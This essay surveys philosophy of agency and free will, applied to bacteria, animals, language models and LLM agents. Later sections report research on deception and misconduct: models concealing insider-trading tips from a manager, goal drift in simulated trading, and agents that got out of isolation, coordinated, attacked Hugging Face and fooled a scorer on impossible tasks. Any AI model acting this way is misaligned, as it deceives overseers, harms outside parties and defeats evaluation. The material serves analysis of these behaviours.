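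They apply the same reasoning to an experiment at Caltech, where researchers recorded neurons in monkeys' brains and used the average firing rates to predict which of eight targets each monkey would reach for. The predictions were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Many different sequences of firing have the same average rate. If one sequence had replaced another with the same average, the monkey would presumably have had the same intention and reached for the same target. By the two tests above, the intention caused the reach and the exact sequence did not.

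The more general description doesn't always pick out what made the difference. If the pigeon had learned to peck only at crimson things, the target's being crimson, rather than its being red, would have made the difference. List and Menzies also describe cases in which both levels make a difference, because even a small change in the brain state would prevent the act. So whether an intention made the difference depends on the facts of each case, and we can't settle it in advance with Kim's general principle.

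Kim anticipated this sort of reply and said that by "cause" he meant something that produces its effect, not merely something that the effect depends on. List and Menzies object that he never explains what production is. If it just means that one event guarantees another, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill produces his failure to become pregnant.

That example is a good objection to one meaning of "produce", but Kim could mean something more physical, such as passing on energy. In that sense Ana's neurons and muscles raise her arm, and her intention adds no further energy. But by the same reasoning, her neurons add nothing to what their atoms do, and few people would conclude that neurons don't cause movements. When we ask whether Ana raised her arm because she intended to vote "yes", we want to know what the movement depended on, and List and Menzies give a good answer. Beebee is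 also fairly confident that some defence of mental causes succeeds, and would bet on one that treats causes as difference-makers.

This condition is in some tension with alternative possibilities, though. For Ana to control her arm, the same intention has to lead to the same movement whichever brain state lies behind it, but for her to have alternatives, the same state of mind has to lead to different acts depending on the brain state. Both can hold in the table because the two histories diverge before she forms an intention. But her opinions about the painting then control her intention less reliably than her intention controls her arm. If brain states like *b* were common, she would often vote against her own judgement. If they are very rare, her opinions control her votes well, but her alternative depends on a state her brain is hardly ever in.

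### Evidence of agency or agency itself

List and Dennett also disagree about what makes Ana an agent. Dennett wrote in 2009 that anything we can predict "usefully and voluminously" from the intentional stance is "by definition" an intentional system. On this definition, being an agent amounts to being usefully described in this way. Elsewhere he speaks of real patterns, so this may not be his whole view.

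For List, explanatory success is only evidence of agency. He compares it to his driving licence, which is a good sign that he can drive but isn't the ability itself. If we explain Ana's behaviour much better by ascribing beliefs and goals to her, we have good reason to think she really has them, just as the success of explanations that mention gravity gives us reason to believe in gravity.

List therefore ascribes choice to a system only if doing so explains its behavior clearly better than the alternatives do. We could say that a simple chess computer considers its moves and chooses the best, or that it follows a fixed rule that takes each position on the board to the next. Since the second description works just as well, List thinks that crediting the computer with free will would be reading too much into it. He says the same about the thermostat.

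Nozick's Martians can predict the stockbroker without the intentional stance, so it matters whether the stance's usefulness is evidence of agency or defines it. On List's view, the Martians merely lack one kind of evidence that the stockbroker is an agent. On Dennett's 2009 definition, we can't say whether he is an agent until we specify who must find the stance useful.

However, List's evidence is weaker than the comparison with gravity suggests. He admits that psychology may be irreducible to physics only in practice, because nobody could carry out the reduction. Physicists appeal to gravity because bodies fall and planets orbit, not because they lack the time to calculate something else. If we need the intentional stance only because we can't do the physics, then our need for it is evidence about us as well as about Ana. List can reply with a better argument, as Dennett did, that even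 the Martians would miss a pattern in what people do.

### What free-will sceptics deny

The philosopher Derk Pereboom and the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky deny that anyone has free will. In List's summary of the sceptics' argument, a supposedly free choice is no more under our control than a reflex or a compulsion, because everything we do results from a physical system developing according to the laws of nature. Ana voted as she did because of her opinions and character, which came from her genes, her upbringing and everything else that had happened to her. She chose none of these things. Randomness in physics wouldn't make her vote free either, since she wouldn't control a random event in her brain any more than a determined one.

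List replies that this sets the standard too high. If freedom required control over everything that formed our characters, nobody could ever be responsible for anything, and we would lose the distinction between a planned crime and harm done by a sleepwalker. He adds that if a scientific journal announced that the universe is deterministic, we would not release every murderer or stop thinking about what to do.

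This shows that the distinction matters to us, but not that it justifies everything we base on it. A sceptic can agree that threats and arguments can influence a murderer's decisions but not a sleepwalker's movements, and that we should lock up dangerous people. She can still deny that the murderer deserves to suffer for what he did. List can't use his framework to refute her, because he defines free will as a capacity that helps to explain behaviour and treats responsibility as a separate, moral question.

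### Where the comparison fails

The sceptic's position also shows that someone can be an agent without having free will. The sceptic can accept that Ana raised her arm because she wanted the museum to have the painting and believed that voting "yes" would help. She can distinguish Davidson's woman who walks to work for the exercise from the one who walks because her car has broken down. She denies only that any of these women is free in the sense required to deserve praise or blame.

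List would disagree. He argues that whenever we explain an act by someone's beliefs and goals, we assume she had several options, assessed them and chose one. On his view, anyone who denies there were alternatives would have to stop explaining behaviour this way and treat people more like air molecules.

But an agent can compare options even if only one of them is open to her. A chess program may examine thirty legal moves, although its code and the position determine which one it will make. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with someone he has longed to see. Unaware that the door is locked, he gladly stays to talk. He couldn't have left, but he stayed because he wanted to. List could answer that the man was still free to try the door. But his wish to talk would explain why he stayed just as well if he had been unable to try. Cyr and Gilley similarly think that the human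 sciences need only possibilities that are open as far as we know.

Determinism also matters much less to agency than to free will. Kenton and colleagues' simulated mouse changes its steps when the experimenter moves the cheese, and it would still do so if a deterministic formula generated every slip on the ice. Similarly, if we learned that the chemistry of *E. coli* was completely deterministic, we would still say that the cell was swimming toward food.

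A simple system can also be an agent without being open to blame. A toad that snaps at cardboard may have made a mistake, but it has done nothing morally wrong. List thinks that great apes probably have free will but largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility requires. Much of the dispute over free will concerns whether people deserve punishment, which has no bearing on whether a toad is trying to catch a worm.

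## A language model answering a prompt

Suppose someone types "Is Toronto the capital of Canada?" and a language model answers "No, the capital is Ottawa." If a friend had said this, we would explain it by saying she knew the answer and wanted to help. Whether the same explanation works for the model depends partly on what happens inside it and partly on what we require of an agent.

### One token at a time

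A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. It deals in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer, so that the list for "capital" comes to reflect the words before it. From the last list it computes a score for every token that could come next. A token with score z has the probability

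P = exp(z / T) / Σ exp(z′ / T),

where the sum covers every possible token and T, the "temperature", is a number that the operator chooses. Suppose "No" scores 2, "Yes" scores 0 and nothing else has a real chance. At a temperature of 1, "No" has a probability of 88%. At 0.5 the figure is 98%, and at 2 it is 73%. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text until the answer is complete.

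Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, describe how developers train such a network. The developers first show it the beginning of an existing text, compare the probabilities it gives for the next token with the token that came next, and adjust all its parameters slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens this way. People then rate the network's answers, and the developers adjust it further to make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. For mathematics and programming, the developers may let the network write several solutions to a problem and reward the better ones.

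### Nothing to lose

Barandiaran helped propose the three conditions for agency that *E. coli* seems to meet: being a distinct individual, being the source of one's activity, and acting by one's own norms. He and Almendros argue that language models fail all three.

A model is not an individual in the required sense, because people build it and keep it running. It is also hard to say whether the individual would be the text passing through the network, the fixed set of operations that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. The model has no norms of its own, because nothing it writes puts its existence at risk and its developers supplied the measure of error that shaped it. It is hardly the source of its activity, since it does nothing until a prompt arrives. Barandiaran and Almendros concede that it comes slightly closer to meeting this last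 condition by reading its own output as it writes.

They describe what models write as "purpose-structured", because the models learned from text that people wrote for purposes, and "purpose-bound", because feedback keeps the answers within limits that people find sensible. But they deny that a model acts with a purpose, since it doesn't care whether it reaches the goal, and they compare ChatGPT to a library that talks.

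One piece of their evidence is weak. They say a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone asks, which suggests it has no standard of its own. Yet they also note that newer "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have self-evaluation built in. Such a model might write that Toronto is the capital of Canada, check this, and correct it before the user sees anything.

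Their main argument doesn't depend on this, and it doesn't rule out all machines. They allow that a self-sustaining network of habits, as well as a metabolism, could make something an agent. A person's habits shape what she does, and what she does strengthens or weakens her habits. A model with fixed parameters has nothing like this, because answering the question about Toronto doesn't change it. The model and the friend differ in this way, but whether that is a difference in agency depends on whether an agent must maintain itself, which the comparison between a bacterium and a flame didn't settle.

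### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a model that draws a token at random does not choose it, because the draw involves no weighing of reasons and no commitment to the result. The random draw can produce different answers to the same prompt, which may look like choosing among alternatives.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows that the random draw that selects each token may have little to do with the rest of the model. He tested Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, whose token scores anyone can inspect. In one test, he gave a model an equipment log with seven warnings and asked whether the log recorded more than five. The model could give "Yes" the higher score and still answer "No", because the program sometimes drew the less likely token. The usual settings ruled out the false answer in most cases, but where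 they left it possible, about one response in five was false.

If the random draw isn't a choice, an operator can remove it without removing a choice, by setting the program to take the highest-scoring token every time. The model will then always say "No" about Toronto, and we can still ask what made "No" score higher than "Yes". If the model does anything like choosing, it does so in the processing that produces the scores.

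Saying that the model is trying to produce tokens with high scores tells us no more than saying that the falling stone maximises a utility function, because the scores simply record which tokens the model tends to produce. The formula for token probabilities does have the same form as the one MacDermott and colleagues use for an imperfect pursuer of a goal, with 1/T in place of their β.

Keshet also argues that a model's outputs, like a thermometer's readings, mean something only to the people who use them. When a person thinks there is a dog in the yard, the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog, whereas a thermometer that shows the wrong temperature is only malfunctioning. Keshet reasons that training rewards the model for matching patterns in text, not for truth, and that a model trained only on text has no contact with the things the text is about.

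The first reason applies only to the first stage of training. Keshet says that models don't sample during training, but are given the correct earlier tokens at each step. In feedback training, however, the model generates its own answers and can be rewarded for correct solutions rather than for resembling existing text.

In reply to the second reason, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that representation doesn't need direct contact. A barometer indicates a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. A drop in air pressure causes both. Likewise, cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. Many models now also take in images. Keshet answers that these models still rely too heavily on text and often describe things that aren't in the picture. But people also misperceive things, so this seems to be a difference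 of degree.

Keshet concludes that language models are not morally responsible for what they write, because responsibility requires someone who can take an act as their own and answer for it. A toad can't do that either, so Keshet could be right about responsibility even if the model is an agent.

### Could prediction require beliefs?

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that a language model has no direct reason to track truth, but that doing so may help it predict text, much as true beliefs about flights help a person plan a journey from Prague to Toronto. They therefore regard whether models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. Their argument answers the common complaint that a model can't represent the world because it only predicts the next word, but it doesn't show that any model does.

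Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from philosophers' theories of representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, match the structure of what it represents, and result from a process of selection. Their main example for the first two is the Othello network. Researchers found its internal pattern for the board using a "probe", a separate program given only the network's internal activity. The probe classified each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers altered the pattern, the network's predicted moves changed. The network also did equally well on games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, although its training had included no games with that opening.

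Another network learned addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where 8 + 7 makes 3. At first it answered every training example correctly but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it could also do new sums. Researchers found that it was now placing the numbers on a circle and adding by moving round it. Unlike the woman with the printed list of advice about umbrellas, the network now worked out its answers instead of looking them up.

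These are small networks that researchers trained for a single task. Results for large models were at first discouraging. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested two methods of reading off from a model's internal activity whether it takes a statement to be true, both failed to generalise in very basic ways. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, then proposed conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. There are four:

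- Accuracy: the state should usually distinguish true statements from false ones.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its answers.
- Coherence: a model that marks "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" as true shouldn't also mark "Toronto is the capital of Canada" as true.
- Uniformity: the same state should mark truth in geography and in chemistry.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies these conditions to current models. The title refers to attention heads, the components that let the list of numbers for one token draw on the lists for others. A probe finds a direction in the model's activity, meaning a combination of numbers that is usually higher for true statements than for false ones. Large models did well on accuracy. They also passed the test for use, since pushing their activity along that direction reliably changed what they did. Probes trained on varied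 subjects found directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate.

This is much better evidence than a correct answer about Ottawa, because the experimenters altered the state and the behaviour changed accordingly. Stimulating a toad's brain and seeing the toad hunt provides the same sort of evidence. The states' moderate coherence counts against calling them full beliefs, though people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

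List draws on work of this kind when he applies his three conditions for free will to AI systems. He thinks we have good reason to see many of them as intentional agents, since looking only at their algorithms would miss what they can do. He also thinks that explaining a system's behaviour in this way already treats it as having options, as it does with people. The system has causal control if its high-level states sometimes explain its outputs better than the details of the algorithm do. The experiments that push a model's activity toward "true" or "false" give some support for thinking that models meet this last condition. As for which thing would be the agent, List says that free will would belong to the whole AI system and not to the computer that runs it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain.

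List offers criteria for free will but doesn't claim that any current system has it. His first condition requires desires as well as beliefs, and the probes provide no evidence about desires. A state that marks "Toronto is the capital" as false could help a model tell the truth, lie, or write dialogue for a character who gets the capital wrong.

### Whose goal is it?

If we tell the same model to answer as a schoolboy who hasn't done his homework, it may well say that Toronto is the capital. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues propose thinking of a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, the helpful assistant who wants to correct our geography is a character, like the schoolboy. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want to kill the king, but he does want to give a good performance. On the strongest version of the role-play view, the model doesn't even want to perform well.

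Shkolnikov reports an experiment that shows one way a model differs from a person playing a game. He told each model to choose secretly from ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked which it had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. A person who has secretly chosen 8 is in a different state from one who has chosen 3. But the text so far completely determines the state of a model with fixed parameters, and that text was the same in every run up to the final question. So no secret choice differed from one run to the next, and the model first made a choice when it was asked to report one. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9%. They can keep to a choice, but only if the text contains it. That text could include notes the model wrote earlier and hid from the user.

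Other experiments by Shkolnikov bear more directly on goals, although they change the prompt and measure the token scores without altering anything inside the network. Each model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a secret tip about a merger and trades on it. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it had information that wasn't public. The models leaned more toward the false "No" in prompts where Amy knew nothing about the tip than in prompts where she already knew. The average difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen, but it depended heavily on the question's phrasing. It was 59 and 25 points with positive phrasing, and only 8 and 1 with negative phrasing. Amy's knowledge therefore affects the answer, as it would if the model were trying to mislead her.

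Shkolnikov told Alpha that its objective was to maximise quarterly returns, and varied whether hiding the tip would save the gains or lose them. This tests whether Alpha hides the tip for profit, because a trader who hid it to make money should stop once hiding it loses money, much as a rat that presses for food should stop once the food is spoiled. With positive phrasing, the instruction to maximise returns increased Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment saved the gains and by 3 points when it lost them. For Qwen the increases were 9 and 4 points. The models were somewhat sensitive to the payoff, but the effect of the instruction never reversed. This is weak evidence against a profit goal, because Shkolnikov's checks suggested that the models had not reliably taken in the payoffs, and a rat that doesn't know its food is spoiled will also keep pressing.

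Telling the models to present the trade as the result of public analysis had a much larger effect. Compared with giving them only the objective and a motive to hide the tip, it raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

Shkolnikov concludes that none of this shows that the model has a goal of its own, because the prompt or the training data could have supplied the goal. He says that an agent must have a goal of its own, and that bacteria have one. But Dennett's reply about designers and selection suggests that a goal's outside origin doesn't disqualify the model. Shkolnikov also mentions a more promising test, which is whether a goal persists when the prompt changes.

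Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that a model playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem it wrote yesterday. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces all the different behaviour. The first reply makes agents very short-lived, but the concept of an agent allows that. The second can explain both the right answer and the schoolboy's wrong one, but it could explain any other answer too unless we can say in advance what a model that wanted to please would never do.

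Goldstein and Levinstein find some evidence of planning in games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. An earlier ChatGPT model offered more generous splits after it had played the role of the one deciding whether to accept. It may have learned to consider the other side, or the earlier text may only have made generous offers a more likely continuation. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the evidence about goals inconclusive.

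### Does training give a model purposes?

If natural selection can give a bacterium's receptors a purpose, perhaps training can do the same for parts of a model. Goldstein and Levinstein think the two processes are similar enough for this. Training preserves parameters that reduce error, much as selection preserves traits that help organisms survive. Mutations are random, while each training step is chosen to reduce error, but this difference doesn't seem to matter because Millikan's account of functions doesn't depend on how variations arise. An internal state that marks true statements could therefore have the function of marking them, if training preserved it because it does so.

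A part of the model can have a purpose without the whole model having a goal, just as a heart can have a purpose without having a goal. On Butlin's more useful account, an agent must learn how its outputs affect what happens to it later. Like the image-sorter AlexNet, a model in the first stage of training fails this test because its outputs do not affect its later inputs. It sees the real next token whatever it predicts. In feedback training on whole answers, however, each token the model writes becomes part of what it reads next, and the reward comes at the end. An early step in a proof may bring no reward itself but make a correct solution possible, like the lever press that comes before the trip to the food tray. By Butlin's test, feedback training might therefore turn a model that is not an agent into one.

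Barandiaran and Almendros describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek used a model trained on rewards to produce about 800,000 examples of reasoning, and then trained smaller models to reproduce them. Butlin denies that a program is an agent if it has only learned to copy another. This has the odd consequence that the original model might be an agent while the smaller models are not, even where they solve the same problem by the same steps. The example of the bacterium with no ancestors raised the same difficulty.

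It is also unclear what the purpose would be. Suppose raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and the model agrees with a user who writes that Toronto is obviously the capital. The model has succeeded if its purpose is to give the kind of answer that earned high ratings, but failed if its purpose is to do what the developers meant the ratings to encourage. The same problem arose with the toad that snaps at cardboard, where we had no agreed way to choose between "food" and "small thing moving lengthwise".

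Either purpose could be the model's own even if it served the developers' interests, whereas *E. coli*'s receptors served its own ancestors. A sheepdog's urge to herd exists largely because it suited shepherds, who bred from the dogs that herded best, yet nobody doubts that the dog is trying to move the sheep. Unlike the model, though, the dog can get hungry, tired or hurt while it herds. Training may give a model's answers a standard of success, but it doesn't make success matter to the model in the way Barandiaran and Almendros require.

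### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton describe agents by seven capacities, each of which can be more or less developed. We can use their list to describe a model that answers a single prompt and has no tools.

| Capacity | In a model answering one prompt |
|---|---|
| Representation | Well developed: internal states track truth and affect the answer |
| Goal-directedness | Takes up goals from the prompt; little evidence of goals that outlast it |
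| Expectation | Unclear: token scores say how likely a token is, not how good its results would be |
| Decision-making | Selects tokens, but perhaps not on the basis of expected results |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Limited in an immediate answer; greater if the model first writes out its reasoning |
| Learning | Can learn from examples in the prompt, but keeps nothing afterwards |
| Autonomy | Low: it waits for a prompt and stops after the answer |

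Chai and Railton say that early versions of ChatGPT only reacted to prompts, and that the content of the prompts controlled the responses. But they don't think a goal has to come from inside the system, and they count even a robotic vacuum cleaner as a simple agent. A language model represents far more than the sponge larva does, but the larva moves toward the light without being asked. Which of them is more of an agent therefore depends on which capacity we mean.

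Some entries in the table depend on questions of fact, so further experiments could change them. We could find out whether the states that track truth become more coherent in larger models, whether a goal survives when we change the character in the prompt, and whether anything in the network estimates the results of an answer before the model gives it.

Other disagreements would remain whatever experiments of this kind showed. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls systems like ChatGPT "agency without intelligence". According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), he contrasts the standard view, on which agency requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, with a broader one that asks how far a system interacts with its surroundings, operates independently and adapts. Barandiaran and Almendros find the broader view too liberal, because not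 everything a system outputs is an action. They and Floridi could accept the same complete account of how a model works and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros would not change their minds even if every capacity except autonomy turned out to be highly developed, because the model would still not maintain itself.

The word "belief" raises a similar problem. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which are systems built around a language model, and points out that theories of mind differ on whether these systems can have beliefs. They can if having a belief is just being disposed to behave and reason in certain ways, but perhaps not if it requires an internal organisation like ours.

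Keshet's position is harder to classify. He thinks there is a fact about whether a model's states mean anything to the model, so he doesn't think the dispute is about words. But he also says that the right functional organisation would not be enough to establish that they do, so it is hard to know what evidence could count in the model's favour.

The question about goals is easier to investigate, but a single answer about Toronto is poor evidence. Romeo shows that he wants Juliet by finding a way over the wall, whereas a model that produces the right word at the first attempt has had no obstacle to overcome.

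## A language-model agent at work on a long task

A language model can do more than answer a single prompt if developers put it inside a program that lets it act, see the result and act again. Suppose someone asks such a system to find out why a company's website is slow. The program gives the model the request and a list of tools, such as one for running commands and one for opening files. The model writes some reasoning and names a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the budget runs out. A long task can produce more text than the model can take in at once, so many systems also let it save notes and read them later. The model's parameters stay the same throughout.

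### What the loop adds

Companies call these systems agents, but Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that the term has no widely accepted definition. In their definitions, OpenAI emphasizes that the system completes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. A program that always took the same five steps, with the model filling in the text at each one, might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

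The loop could change some of the verdicts on a model that answers a single prompt. If a command fails, the model can read the error message and try something else, so it can now look for another way to reach its goal, as Romeo did when a wall blocked his path. It may also pass Kenton and colleagues' test, because if someone swapped the effects of two commands, a capable model, unlike a thermostat, could notice and start using the other one without any retraining. Planning, self-monitoring and autonomy, three of the capacities on Chai and Railton's list, all have more scope when a system works for hours without a new prompt. It can also use its notes to learn during the task.

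Barandiaran and Almendros would have less reason to change their minds, because the system still doesn't maintain itself and a slow website threatens the company's existence rather than the model's.

The loop also doesn't guarantee that a system is pursuing its task, since a program that picked commands at random would act, get a result and act again too. To find out, we have to look at how the system uses the actions available to it.

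### Measuring blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether models use the abilities they have toward a goal that someone gives them. They wanted to separate this from success, since a clumsy builder may be doing her best while an expert slacks. MacDermott and colleagues' score, by contrast, measures how well a goal predicts what a system does, whatever its abilities. Everitt and colleagues define

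goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) / (best result its abilities allow − result of random actions).

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model is given three, four or five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and measurements are often off by a tenth of a block's height, so a careful builder measures each block several times. Everitt and colleagues also tested how well the model measures by asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated which blocks it would choose if it measured as well when building. Suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the model's measuring ability would let it reach 17. If its towers average 16.5 centimetres,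 it has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres, so it scores 0.75.

In another task, the model receives the heights of the blocks and must divide them into two towers as close to equal in height as possible, which takes only reasoning. In a longer version, it must also build the towers, while the environment replaces about a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. In the longest version, the model doesn't receive the heights, so it must measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them.

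Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. None scored 1 on the two tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came so close that chance could explain the gap. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built poorly matched towers anyway. The longer text didn't explain the decline. Despite being nearly perfect at building towers to specification, GPT-4o did no better than other models when it also had to plan them.

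The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its results improved but still fell short of what its abilities allowed.

A low score is harder to interpret. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that measures only once may be pursuing brevity at the expense of the tower. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only the pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A high score doesn't establish agency either, because a thermostat that regulated a room as well as its parts allowed would presumably score 1.

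### Keeping to a goal

Everitt and colleagues had trouble testing reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested several reasoning models and other newer models in a simulated stock market. Each model had instructions to maximise profit but received news and messages pressing it to favour companies with low emissions. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost perfectly to the goal of maximising profit.

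The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted toward low emissions. They could read its whole record of trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further in the same direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably went back to pursuing profit. In a related experiment, several models put new money into the right shares but never sold the wrong ones.

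Menon and colleagues also let some models trade for profit for 15 rounds and then rewrote the original instructions to ask for low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried on trading for profit, while the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. Shkolnikov had suggested that if a goal survives a change of prompt, this is evidence that the goal belongs to the model. The persistence of the profit goal looks like such a case, but the record of the 15 rounds was still in the text, and a model that merely continued the pattern would have done the same. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may be harder to divert from their instructions.

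Looking at a model's internal activity can help show whether it failed because it wasn't pursuing a goal or because it was mistaken about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move through a grid to a goal square. They used the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of the grid, which placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. About 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on this map, which suggests that many of the model's errors came from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

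However, Arghal and colleagues haven't shown that the model uses the map. When they altered the activity they had read the map from, one layer at a time, the model's moves didn't change. They also found that when a grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, though it had nothing to do with the task, and three quarters of the model's wrong moves were toward it. They suspect the model learned in training that keys matter in games.

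Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* that something like a goal causes a model's actions. They asked a model to write programs with several steps, such as one that checks whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They identified 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next step. Three tokens before the model began writing the code for a step, they could decode this output into a description of the step that was at least partly correct about 90% of the time. When they inserted the same output while the model was writing in a different programming language, the model usually wrote code for the same step in that language. The internal state therefore precedes the action, helps cause it, and can produce the same step through different code.

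The model doesn't seem to carry this state forward as it writes. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that it keeps rereading the task and comparing it with the code so far. When they changed what the attention heads read from the task description partway through a step, the model switched to a different step. Someone who checks her shopping list at every shelf has a goal, but she depends on the list to keep it. The prompt also supplied the steps in these experiments, and models of this size did not reliably persist when they met planted obstacles.

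### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from the AI safety group Redwood Research and published the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

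Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They set out to get a passing score anyway by fooling the program that scored their work. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. An AI system reviewed the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 showed an interest in solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 showed a wish to help other agents. METR did not have time to check these figures carefully.

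We can better explain what the agents did if we describe their beliefs as well as their goals. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any of their tasks, and METR understands that the scorer would have accepted it. Yet they spent days on elaborate schemes to make their answers look honest, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. If we knew only that they wanted a passing score and how the scorer really worked, we would have expected them to submit the answers and stop.

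A full mechanical account would trace every token through the network in each of 700 runs. Like the Martians' account of the stockbroker, it would not by itself show what the runs had in common. A much simpler mechanical account is a more serious alternative. Newcomers may have found a board full of messages about cheating and continued the pattern, as Menon and colleagues' models continued an earlier trader's drift. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope but went on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Imitation may well partly explain why the attack spread so fast.

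It explains less well why agents changed their plans when they learned something new. One of the leading agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software in its own task. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, much as a rat stops pressing a lever for spoiled food. This would be good evidence of a goal, but the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of budget.

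The agents' ultimate goals are much less clear. Some took part in experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the others useful information. This looks like altruism, and some wrote that it was, but others reasoned that they had little chance of passing anyway and so had almost nothing to lose. The behaviour could come from a wish to help their peers, a wish to beat the scorer by any available means, or a tendency to play whatever role the messages suggested. An experimenter would have to rerun the agents under different conditions to tell these explanations apart, but METR had no access to the main model involved. Its investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

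Even when the evidence for a goal is strong, the goal has to be described narrowly. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they worked hard to deceive the scorer. Someone who assumed they had a general desire to deceive would have made bad predictions.

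In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) uses the incident to answer the objection that software has no goals apart from its operator's. He says that another AI agent, not a human, supplied the goal of hacking Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack, but METR classified only 25 of the 100 agents as joining because of an assignment or a division of labour. Most seem to have adopted the attack as a means to a passing score, which they wanted because people had set them a test. So although the agents came up with the attack themselves, it served an end that was at least partly OpenAI's.

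### Which thing is the agent?

METR counts each run of a model as one agent, but there are other ways to count. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home connection has been using a defence contractor's network. We could count eighteen Claudes, one Claude, or a single agent made up of all the models.

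The model's weights, or parameters, are a poor candidate for the agent. The same weights can be used for thousands of tasks at once, each with a different goal, and they do nothing until a computer runs them. Most of the activity in July came from a single model, but its copies had different tasks and budgets. Agents also disagreed. One decided the attack was malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked whether to email a researcher for access to some data, and dropped the idea when a third objected on ethical grounds.

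A single running copy is a better candidate for the agent, because it has one task and one history. The agents seem to have treated each running copy as a separate agent too. The one that started the message board passed its research to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget, and the newcomer chose a name to distinguish itself from the first. METR could usually trace each name to a single run.

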